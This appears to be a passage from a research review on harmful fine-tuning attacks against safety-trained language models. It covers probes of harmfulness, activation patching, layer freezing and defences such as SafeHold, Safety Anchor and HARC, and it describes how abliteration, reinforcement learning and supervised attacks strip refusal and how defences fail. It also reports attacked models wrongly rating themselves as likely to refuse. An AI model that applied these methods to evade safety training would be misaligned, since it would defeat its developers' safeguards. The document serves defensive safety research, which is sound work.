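| Depth in the model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 0.81–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.94 |
| About 45% | 0.79–0.87 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 |
| About 60% | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 |
| About 75% | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.76–0.83 |

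Recalibration worked well at the shallower depths and poorly at the deeper ones. On OLMo-2-7B, the deepest probe did about as well as calling everything harmful. On Llama, the new threshold raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in four.

In the stricter test with separate requests, recalibration raised the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests) from 0.602 to 0.713. The false alarm rate was 4% to 9%, which implies that the recalibrated probe caught only about half of the harmful requests. A probe can miss this many and still have a good AUROC. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to catching 57% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 5%.

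Recalibrating also lowers accuracy slightly when no attack has happened. Lee and colleagues tried it on a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

Probe thresholds are unreliable even without harmful fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A developer would have to recalibrate the threshold for new users as well as after changing the model's weights.

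### How much comes from words and pre-training

Two of Lee and colleagues' comparisons affect how to interpret the surviving AUROC. The first is with a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words of the 400 requests and scored 0.834 to 0.846 under cross-validation. The frozen probes scored higher in 67 of the 72 cases, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same requests they were trained on.

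The other comparison is with base models that never had safety training. Lee and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models exactly the same input tokens as the safety-trained versions, and trained new probes on each base model.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the request | 0.834–0.846 |
| Hidden states of base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Hidden states of safety-trained models | 0.946–0.976 |

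The safety-trained model scored higher at every depth, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. This small gain may not come from safety training specifically, because these models also had general training as chat assistants, and the comparison can't separate the two.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on an attacked model is poor evidence that any safety training has survived, because a probe on a model that never had safety training would score about the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that the surviving separability belongs to the pre-trained representation. This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's finding that base, chat and abliterated models detect harm almost equally well.

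This is the most plausible reading, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. The researchers trained the frozen probes on safety-trained models, so the probes may rely partly on features that safety training added. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the base model and apply it, unchanged, to the attacked model. The transfer results suggest that such a probe might well work, since a direction learned on base models remained useful in chat models after safety training.

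Where a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests came from matters a good deal for the claim that harmful fine-tuning leaves its *safety* intact internally, though it hardly matters for building a detector. It matters for that claim because a base model can make the distinction too. It can tell a request for a bomb recipe from one for a soup recipe because it has read a great deal about both, but it has no particular tendency to refuse either.

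### Whether the model uses the distinction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening on its hidden states or by giving it a task that requires that information.

Even in intact models, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may contribute little to refusal. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched for directions along which safety-trained models varied much more than their base versions. These directions separated harmful from harmless requests well. They then removed several of these directions from six models, one at a time. In four of the models, at least one removal measurably reduced refusal, but which one differed from model to model, and some removals increased refusal. In the other two models, no removal detectably reduced refusal.

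*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) looked for evidence that models use the information probes can decode, without intervening on the models. It studied the answers that models refuse to give, rather than the harmfulness of requests. Linear probes could predict many of these answers from hidden states. The researchers then had the models make pairwise comparisons, converted the choices into a ranking, and checked whether it correlated with the probes' predictions. A correlation would suggest that the same information affects the models' decisions, though the predictions and decisions could both depend on something else.

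Kabir and Tiganj (2026) provide the most direct evidence on attacked models in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful in three ways, then asked the models to judge the requests they were now answering.

Their supervised fine-tuning attack used 64 harmful requests with compliant answers. The reinforcement learning attack used harmful requests without any prepared answers. The model wrote four answers to each request, and a judge model gave each answer a reward $r$ that was higher the more it violated a safety policy. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

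$$A^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. The model therefore learned from its own answers and never had to imitate anyone else's. The remaining method was abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction from the weights without any training.

All three produced models that scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj then showed the models harmful requests and asked whether each one violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would contain guidance someone could act on. The models chose from lettered options, and the researchers read the judgement from the probabilities of the letters, so a model didn't have to write a well-formed answer.

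In the table, the harmfulness scores are for Qwen and then Llama.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging harmful requests | Judgements collapse | About as good as the original model | Weaker on Qwen, near the original on Llama |
| Harmfulness before reflection | 4.8 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 5.0 | Near the maximum |
| Harmfulness after reflection | 4.1 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.7 | Moderate fall on Qwen, larger on Llama |
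| Similarity of hidden states to the original | Lowest | Highest | Varies by model |
| Restoring the refusal direction | Almost no effect | Partial recovery | Strong recovery |

The models trained by reinforcement learning would rate a request as a clear violation that a safe assistant should refuse, and then answer it when asked directly. Although the distinction between harmful and harmless requests no longer stopped them from complying, they could evidently still use it to make judgements, which is more than any probe result shows.

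A model that can judge a request when asked may not use that judgement when deciding how to respond. Kabir and Tiganj's reflection test tried to connect the two by instructing the model to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. On Qwen, this instruction lowered the reinforcement-learning model's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0, the minimum, but barely changed the supervised model's score.

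The contrast between the supervised and reinforcement-learning models disappears on Llama. The paper describes the supervised models' sensitivity to reflection as negligible, but the supervised Llama model's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning model's fall from 5.0 to 2.7. The test also used only harmful requests. An instruction that raises the possibility of refusing might make a model refuse more requests of every kind, so showing that the model was applying its own judgement of harm would require a comparison with harmless requests.

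The models' self-descriptions are an even worse guide. When asked how likely they were to refuse harmful requests, the attacked Qwen models generally rated themselves as very likely to refuse.

### Broad drift and preserved geometry

Kabir and Tiganj interpret supervised fine-tuning as broad drift that damages the model's recognition of harm, and reinforcement learning as a change of behaviour that leaves its internal geometry largely in place. They measured the geometry in two ways on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. One was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the hidden states of the same requests in two models, after subtracting each model's average,

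$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the requests have the same arrangement relative to one another. The second measure, representational similarity analysis, compares the two models' tables of distances between requests.

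By both measures, the reinforcement-learning models stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in later layers, while the supervised models drifted furthest at nearly every depth. But CKA ignores the changes that cause trouble for a frozen probe. If fine-tuning moves every hidden state by the same vector, subtracting the averages removes the shift. If it rotates them all together, CKA stays the same. CKA can therefore be high even when the probe's old threshold is useless, or when the probe no longer ranks requests correctly. "Preserved geometry" here means that the requests keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has moved.

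The last row of the table comes from an intervention. The researchers took the refusal direction $v$ from the original model and moved the attacked model's hidden state $h$ along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \lambda\left(h_{\text{base}}^\top v - h^\top v\right)v.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the hidden state has as much of the refusal direction as the original model would have had on the same request, and everything else stays as the attack left it. This repaired the abliterated models well, as expected, because the edit had removed that direction. It did almost nothing for the supervised models, so their failure to refuse can't be explained only by how much of this direction they express.

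It is much less certain how far the verdict on supervised fine-tuning applies to other attacks. Kabir and Tiganj updated all the weights, with a learning rate a hundred times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The Llama model's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.3% to zero on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model in that state might misjudge a harmful request only because it misjudges nearly everything. Qwen's mathematics score fell less, from 83.8% to 74.6%, but its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%.

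The compared models weren't equally harmful on every test either. On requests pooled from two other benchmarks, the supervised Llama model complied with 46% and the reinforcement-learning one with 81%. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they couldn't match the training settings, which may partly explain the difference in drift, and that they didn't repeat the training with other random seeds.

LoRA attacks can remove refusal with far less collateral damage than heavy supervised fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues, for example, found that the MMLU score did not change. *Behind Harmful Compliance* found that harm judgements collapse after heavy supervised fine-tuning, but this does not show how a light LoRA attack with a hundred examples would affect them.

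### Why one study found almost no change and another found large shifts

As Zhao and colleagues added harmful fine-tuning data, harmfulness scores stayed mostly unchanged, but Lee and colleagues found that most of their old thresholds became nearly useless. The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for the different results is partly conjecture.

Dose is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues used 50 to 400 examples and saw a smaller change than Lee and colleagues, who used at most 100. If dose alone explained the difference, the larger doses should have produced the larger change. However, the size of the weight update depends on the learning rate and the number of passes as well as the number of examples.

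The token position probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues computed their score at the last token of the instruction, where hidden states mostly cluster by harmfulness. Lee and colleagues applied their probes to the last token of the whole input. In a chat format, that token comes after the instruction, where hidden states tend to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. An intact model refuses most harmful requests, so a probe trained at that position could easily learn signs of refusal along with signs of harm. Once the attack removes the refusal, harmful requests would lose the signs of refusal and score more like harmless ones.

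This would explain why so many frozen probes labelled everything harmless. It may also explain why recalibration worked less well deeper in Llama and OLMo, if the later layers carry more information about the reply. If the conjecture is right, the scores of harmful requests should fall further than those of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' measure of movement averages over requests, so it can't confirm this.

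The two measures also differ in what they can detect, because Zhao and colleagues averaged their score over all layers. If each layer contributed equally and the score vanished in the last quarter of them, the average would fall by only a quarter, while a probe at one of those layers would show the whole loss. If the researchers recomputed the centres after the attack, their score would resemble a new probe more than a frozen one, and the two studies wouldn't disagree.

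The source of the training answers is another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues used the attacked model's own answers, which may take less internal change to learn, while the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from elsewhere. Kabir and Tiganj's results fit this explanation, since their reinforcement learning also used the model's own answers and changed its hidden states least. But the hundredfold difference in learning rate could explain that result equally well, so the explanation remains a guess.

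An experiment could separate most of these explanations by attacking one model with both kinds of answers, then reading both token positions with the original centres and with recomputed ones.

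## Where recognition stops leading to refusal, and attempts to keep the link

If an attacked model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones, the attack may have broken the link between recognition and refusal at a particular layer. A developer could then find that layer and protect it. To test this idea, Lee and colleagues found the depth at which they could restore refusal in an attacked model, then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack.

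### Patching original hidden states into an attacked model

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one model with the matching one from another, to see whether behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues ran the original and the attacked model side by side:

1. They gave both models the same harmful request.
2. At one chosen layer, they overwrote the attacked model's hidden states for the whole prompt with those of the original model. The attacked model's later layers then ran as usual, with all the changes the attack had made to them.
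3. They fed the token that the attacked model chose to both models and overwrote the new hidden state at the same layer. They repeated this for every token of the answer.
4. They counted how many answers were refusals, then started again at another layer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31, refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. After an attack with a dose of 100, patching at layer 12 produced refusals to at most 5% of harmful requests. Patching at layer 15 produced refusals to 77% to 91%, and patching at layer 18 to 90% to 93%, close to the original model's 92% to 96%. The recovery depth, defined as the shallowest tested layer where patching restores at least half of the refusals that it restores at the last layer, was layer 15 in all three training runs. The other five models showed a similar jump between about 47% and 81% of the way through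 their layers.

Lee and colleagues patched in hidden states from other requests to check whether overwriting thousands of numbers simply disrupts the model's answer and triggers a stock refusal. States from a harmless request never produced more than 10% refusals. States from a different harmful request produced about half as many refusals as usual at layer 18 and nearly as many as usual at layer 27. So the patch works because of what the original model has computed about the request, and in the middle layers it works best when the states come from the same request.

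The experiment shows that the attacked model's later layers can still produce a refusal given the right input. It doesn't show which part of that input matters, because the patch replaces the whole hidden state. Restoring only the refusal direction worked much less well. The best attempt on Llama brought refusal back to 37%. An attempt on Qwen2.5-14B reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original model had refused.

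The researchers also took the difference between the two models' hidden states, found the single direction that captured most of it, and restored only that direction. This recovered 89% to 100% of the effect of a full patch on OLMo-2-13B, but at most 39% on Llama and Yi. Kabir and Tiganj had also found that restoring the refusal direction had almost no effect on models attacked by supervised fine-tuning. The attack therefore did more than weaken one signal in most of these models.

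### Freezing the layers up to the recovery depth

Patching in the original hidden states at layer 15 is enough to make Llama refuse, so the attack seems to do its essential damage at or below that layer. Lee and colleagues therefore froze layers 0 to 17 of the model's 32 layers and let the attack train only the layers above. They chose layer 17 because the average recovery depth in a separate set of runs was there, so the frozen layers covered both estimates.

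After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, Llama refused 0% to 1% of harmful requests, just as it did without the freeze. The other five models, each frozen at its own recovery depth, refused at most 4%. Training all the weights of the unfrozen layers instead of LoRA matrices made no difference on Llama.

Choosing different layers did not help much either. An earlier defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, freezes a band of middle layers that its developers located by another method. Lee and colleagues tested it on four models for which a band had been published. Refusal rates after the attack were between 0% and 19%, and on all four models the researchers could not distinguish the effect of freezing the published band from that of freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. The defence had performed better in its original evaluation, which used ordinary instructions and data with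 backdoors rather than openly harmful pairs.

Patching the models that had been attacked under the freeze showed where refusal could now be restored.

| Model | Number of layers | Recovery depth without freezing | Last frozen layer | Recovery depth with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 17 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 15–18 | 16 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 20 | 22–23 |
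| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 36–40 | 39 | 43 |

Some of this upward movement is inevitable. The original and attacked models are identical up to the last frozen layer, so patching at or below that layer changes nothing and any recovery must happen higher up. On OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the frozen layers also didn't reach the recovery depth of every unrestricted run. The Llama result is the informative one, because patching had almost no effect for several layers above the boundary and started to work only about ten layers up.

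Lee and colleagues moved the boundary between frozen and trainable layers in Llama to see whether the recovery depth followed it. With only layers 0 to 5 frozen, the recovery depth stayed at 15, so the attack still did its damage at the same depth when the layers there could be trained. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, the recovery depth moved to 29 or 30, and with layers 0 to 27 frozen, it was at least 30.

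They also patched hidden states in the opposite direction, from the attacked model into the original. States from layers 28, 30 and 31 of the model attacked under the freeze cut the original's refusal rate from about 94% to zero. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 70% to 85%, so the late layers did contain the new damage.

### Why a place to restore refusal isn't a place to protect it

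A toy model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

$$r = b \cdot a \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is how harmful the request looks, $a$ is what the lower layers do with that information and $b$ is what the upper layers do. At first $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so a harmful request with $x = 1$ gives $r = 1$ and the model refuses. Now an attack sets $a$ to 0. If we patch in the original output of the lower layers, $r$ goes back to 1, and we might conclude that the safety of the model depends on protecting $a$. But if we freeze $a$ at 1, training can set $b$ to 0 instead, and the model again complies.

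Patching shows where one attack did its damage, but freezing layers changes which solutions are available to the next attack, and training has to find only one that works. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the total weight change shrank to as little as 55% of its size without freezing, but the average change to each matrix that was still trainable grew by up to 57%.

Research on editing facts in language models provides a precedent. Lee and colleagues note that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

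Restricting fine-tuning to the last layer preserves refusal much better in some models than in others. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 13% on four of the six models, although many of their answers became much less harmful. OLMo-2-7B kept 66% to 73% of its refusals, and OLMo-2-13B kept 90% to 96%. But a provider that lets customers change only one layer is offering a much narrower fine-tuning service.

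The recovery depth doesn't mark where the model writes its refusal direction either. In the four original models that Lee and colleagues checked, the last layers to write that direction were above the recovery depth in two and below it in two. Removing the direction at the final layer alone stopped refusal. Refusal therefore depends on the signal reaching the output, so an attack can interfere with it in many places along the way.

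### Where freezing helps

Freezing layers protects refusal against small amounts of harmful data. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama refused at most 5% of harmful requests with no layers frozen, but 91% to 96% with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The protection held at ten examples and had collapsed by twenty-five. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model preserved only 16% to 24% of refusals after five examples, so the position of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number.

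The useful range of doses depends on the model. At a dose of 25, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95% to 98% of requests, while Tulu refused 21% to 52% and Qwen 33% to 60%.

A provider is more likely to see a little harmful data in an otherwise ordinary dataset. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on a hundred examples and varied how many were harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers separately.

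| Harmful share of the data | Refusal without freezing | Refusal with freezing | Answers judged unsafe with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

The frozen model still learned the legitimate task, though slightly less well. So freezing could protect a customer whose dataset contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose what share of the data is harmful.

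Even at a dose of 100, freezing layers reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, although refusal didn't return. The share fell only slightly on Llama, from 94–98% to 89–92%, but on OLMo-2-13B it fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had almost no effect on this share.

The two measures disagree because Lee and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". Across the six models, answers that contained no such phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30% of the total when the layers were frozen. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when the attacked Llama model was asked for a program to steal company data, it repeated the request and added that doing so was illegal and unethical. This answer doesn't help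 the attacker, but the phrase search doesn't count it as a refusal. The near-zero refusal rate therefore understates what freezing preserved in some models, especially OLMo-2-13B.

### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and a refusal can fail after it has begun. Even a precise account of the layers would not show when it fails. The patching experiment can't show how often refusals fail partway through, because the researchers replaced the hidden state at every token of the answer, not only at the start.

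In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful programming examples from the CyberStrike dataset. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by the model's initial probability of refusing.

| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Ended in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

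Even when the initial probability of refusing was above 0.9, 69% of the answers became harmful. The rate was 76% in the middle group, but with so few requests, the difference is too small to show that a higher initial probability helped. These results come from one model after one attack, so the exact rates may not hold for other models or attacks.

A model that begins a refusal may not continue it. Suppose it begins one with probability 0.9 and then has a 95% chance of continuing it at each of the next 20 tokens. The chance that it begins the refusal and continues it through all 20 is $0.9 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 32%. An attack can therefore do a lot of damage by making the model slightly less likely to continue refusing at each later token, even if the first token looks almost normal.

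Some attacks do suppress refusal at the start of the answer. Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on 300 general harmful examples from the LLM-LAT dataset, and the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. They measured this on different requests, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that different training data can break refusal at different points in the answer.

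### SafeHold: training on whole refusals

Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, protects both the start of a refusal and its continuation. The provider picks eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal text before seeing any customer data. At every training step, it adds two safety terms to the customer's ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

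The anchoring term compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer with those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)},$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $v$ after prompt $i$, and $q_i(v)$ is the original model's probability. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. The refusal term is ordinary training on the standard refusal. If the refusal consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and $s_i$ is the prompt,

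$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(y_c \mid s_i, y_1, \dots, y_{c-1}).$$

The customer's data pulls the model towards compliance at each step, and these two terms pull it back towards refusal.

Tian and colleagues tested the defence on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using entirely harmful training data. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the models and three sets of harmful programming requests.

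| Safety terms during fine-tuning | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchoring only | 71.9% |
| Anchoring and the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal, no anchoring | 43.3% |
| Anchoring and the whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

The gap between 61.7% and 23.1% is the best evidence that the later tokens matter, since these two versions differ only in whether training covers the rest of the refusal. Models also vary widely around the average. With SafeHold, Llama-3.2-3B complied with between 6% and 16% of requests in each of the three sets, but Mistral-7B still complied with 32% to 45%.

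Before any fine-tuning, the original models had an average attack success rate of 52.0%. SafeHold therefore added to their existing safety by teaching them to refuse harmful programming requests that they used to answer. Part of its advantage over other defences may come from this extra refusal training. The attack success rate also fell during the attack, from 36.3% after one pass through the data to 23.1% after two.

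SafeHold seems to have preserved some of the models' internal geometry too, although its loss uses only output probabilities. The harmfulness direction turned by 20.4° on average, compared with 54.4° without a defence. The probability of opening with a refusal recovered to between 0.34 and 0.77.

Doubling or halving the weight of the refusal term made the defence much worse. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the average attack success rate was 35% at the default weight, 70% at half that weight and 59% at double. The paper used a single training seed for these comparisons, so some of the difference may be chance.

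The results for harmless requests are also puzzling. Models fine-tuned without a defence refused 59% of the harmless requests in XSTest while complying with nearly all harmful requests. Models with SafeHold refused 2.7% of the harmless XSTest requests, and the models that Lee and colleagues attacked refused almost none.

Most importantly, SafeHold works only if the provider runs the training. It can't protect open weights, because anyone who fine-tunes them can leave out both safety terms.

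### Safety Anchor: fixing the last hidden state

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem as the freezing experiments, that training can get around a constraint inside the model. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the original. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, although the weights' distance from the original hardly changed. In another test, they limited how far the hidden states could move, and the share of harmful answers still rose from 12% to 59% while the distance the hidden states had moved stayed about the same.

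Their defence acts on the hidden state at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. The score of each possible token $t$ is the dot product

$$\text{score}(t) = h_{\text{final}}^\top w_t,$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final hidden state and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for the token. Whatever the earlier layers do, they can affect the choice of token only through $h_{\text{final}}$. Lu and colleagues call this a geometric bottleneck.

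Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful requests, the safety anchors, through the original model and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h_{\text{original}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $K$ anchor requests. The main experiments used eight anchors and multiplied the penalty by 50.

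Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Without a defence, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 70.7% of harmful requests. With the penalty, this fell to 5.7%, and average performance on the ordinary tasks barely changed. On one of the tasks, the share of harmful answers stayed below 10% when harmful examples made up 30% of the data.

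A single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. This is probably because the original model's final hidden states for different harmful requests lie close together, so holding one in place seems to hold its neighbours too. The average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5 for harmful requests' states, compared with 6.8 for those of harmless requests.

Lu and colleagues also applied the penalty at other layers. With the penalty at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful, and at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% still were. The share fell to 5.8% only at the final layer. This fits well with Lee and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuning can use any trainable layers above the protected one to undo what the protection preserved.

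But the bottleneck argument directly covers only the first token of the answer. Although every token must pass through a final hidden state, Lu and colleagues' penalty applies only to the state at the end of the request, which determines that first token. If this state is exactly the same as in the original model, the first-token probabilities are the same too. The penalty therefore constrains almost the same thing as SafeHold's anchoring term, and neither directly constrains the rest of the answer.

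Tian and colleagues tested the method, under the name SBR (safety bottleneck regularisation), on fully harmful data and found an average attack success rate of 73.1%. SBR limited the rate to 41% on one benchmark with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but the rate was still 97% with Mistral-7B. The average is close to the 71.9% they measured with anchoring alone in their ablation. Their attack was much harsher than those in Lu and colleagues' tests, with a learning rate 20 times as high and no harmless examples in the data, so unprotected later tokens may only partly explain the result.

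Like SafeHold, the method works only if the provider controls the training run. It also relies on the original model refusing the anchor requests, because it preserves whatever response the model already gave to them.

### HARC: coupling harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. If harmful requests can activate the first without the second, another possible repair is to train the model so that these requests always activate both. *HARC* does this before release, so the defence is part of the published weights.

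For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the similarity between the hidden state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{refuse}}).$$

HARC's loss for harmful requests falls to zero once the hidden state's similarity with each of the two directions reaches 0.5. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity with either direction. HARC applies the same kind of loss to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some jailbreaks hide the harm in the request but not in the answer. Two further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

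The formula raises two quantities separately on the same requests, so nothing in it makes refusal depend on recognising harm, despite the name. The researchers say the coupling arises indirectly over training, and they found that the two directions became much more closely aligned in the trained layers.

HARC works well against the jailbreaks it was designed for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to four kinds of jailbreak fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.63 to 0.13. Both models also refused fewer harmless XSTest requests than before. But much of the gain came from the ordinary refusal training. On three of the jailbreaks, training with only the refusal and behaviour-preserving terms lowered Llama's score from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding the coupling losses lowered it to 0.12. Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to defend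 against, apparently because they barely activated either direction to begin with.

The paper's main threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, but an appendix tests harmful fine-tuning. On Llama, HARC lost its protection after roughly 160 harmful examples, about as quickly as a model with plain refusal training. This number can't be compared directly with Lee and colleagues' doses because the training settings differed.

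A defence called circuit breakers, which redirects the hidden states of harmful text more broadly than HARC does, partially resisted up to about 400 examples. RepBend held throughout the test, but it had already made the model refuse 88% of harmless XSTest requests. The researchers suspect that HARC is easy to undo, and does little damage to other abilities, because it changes only a small part of the hidden state. The comparison with circuit breakers supports this, but it is only one comparison on one model.

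### Training against probes

Another way to use the internal harmfulness signal is to add a probe's output to the training loss, so that the model learns from that signal as well as from the text it writes. Results from September 2026 suggest that safety obtained this way can be very fragile. In one case, fine-tuning the model on harmless data raised its StrongREJECT score, where higher means more harmful answers, from 0.09 to 0.83, while ordinary Llama 3 stayed at 0.12.

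This failure can happen without an attacker. A developer might publish such a model after it had passed every safety test, and a customer fine-tuning it on legitimate data could remove its protection without noticing. Qi and colleagues had also found that harmless data can weaken ordinary safety training, but in their Alpaca experiment Llama 2 still refused most of the requests it had refused before.

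## Recognising harm and being able to produce it

SafeHold, Safety Anchor and HARC all try to keep a model refusing. Whether a model refuses is separate from what it could write if it stopped refusing, which is what an attacker wants. Researchers blur this distinction by using the phrase "harmful representations" in two senses. Some mean the harmfulness representation, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is what probes of requests detect. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, mean the representations of harmful text, which are the hidden states from which a model predicts the next words of a harmful answer.

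A model can have one of these abilities without the other because they require very different amounts of information. A yes-or-no label for whether a request is harmful contains at most one bit, far less than the instructions for carrying the request out. Most people can see that a request for nerve gas is dangerous without knowing how to make it. A probe's perfect AUROC on requests is therefore no evidence of whether the model could write the answers.

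This also helps to explain why harmful fine-tuning takes so few examples. Ten examples couldn't teach a model chemistry or programming. But if the model can already write the answers, the attack only has to make it start writing them and keep going.

### Early evidence that the ability survives safety training

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 supplied most of the early evidence. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied tiny models whose abilities they could check exactly. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a's and adding one.

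If $f$ is the old ability (counting a) and $g$ is the extra step (adding one), the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, they could remove the wrapper and restore the original count by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. A linear probe could still read that count from the hidden states. Larger learning rates did more damage to the old ability.

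They also trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. The most effective method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model trained only on stories without twists. They then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Twists, model that had unlearned them | Twists, model that had never seen them |
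|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model that had once been able to write twists was well ahead of the control model for the first few hundred training steps. Without that comparison, fast relearning might only mean that twists are easy to learn.

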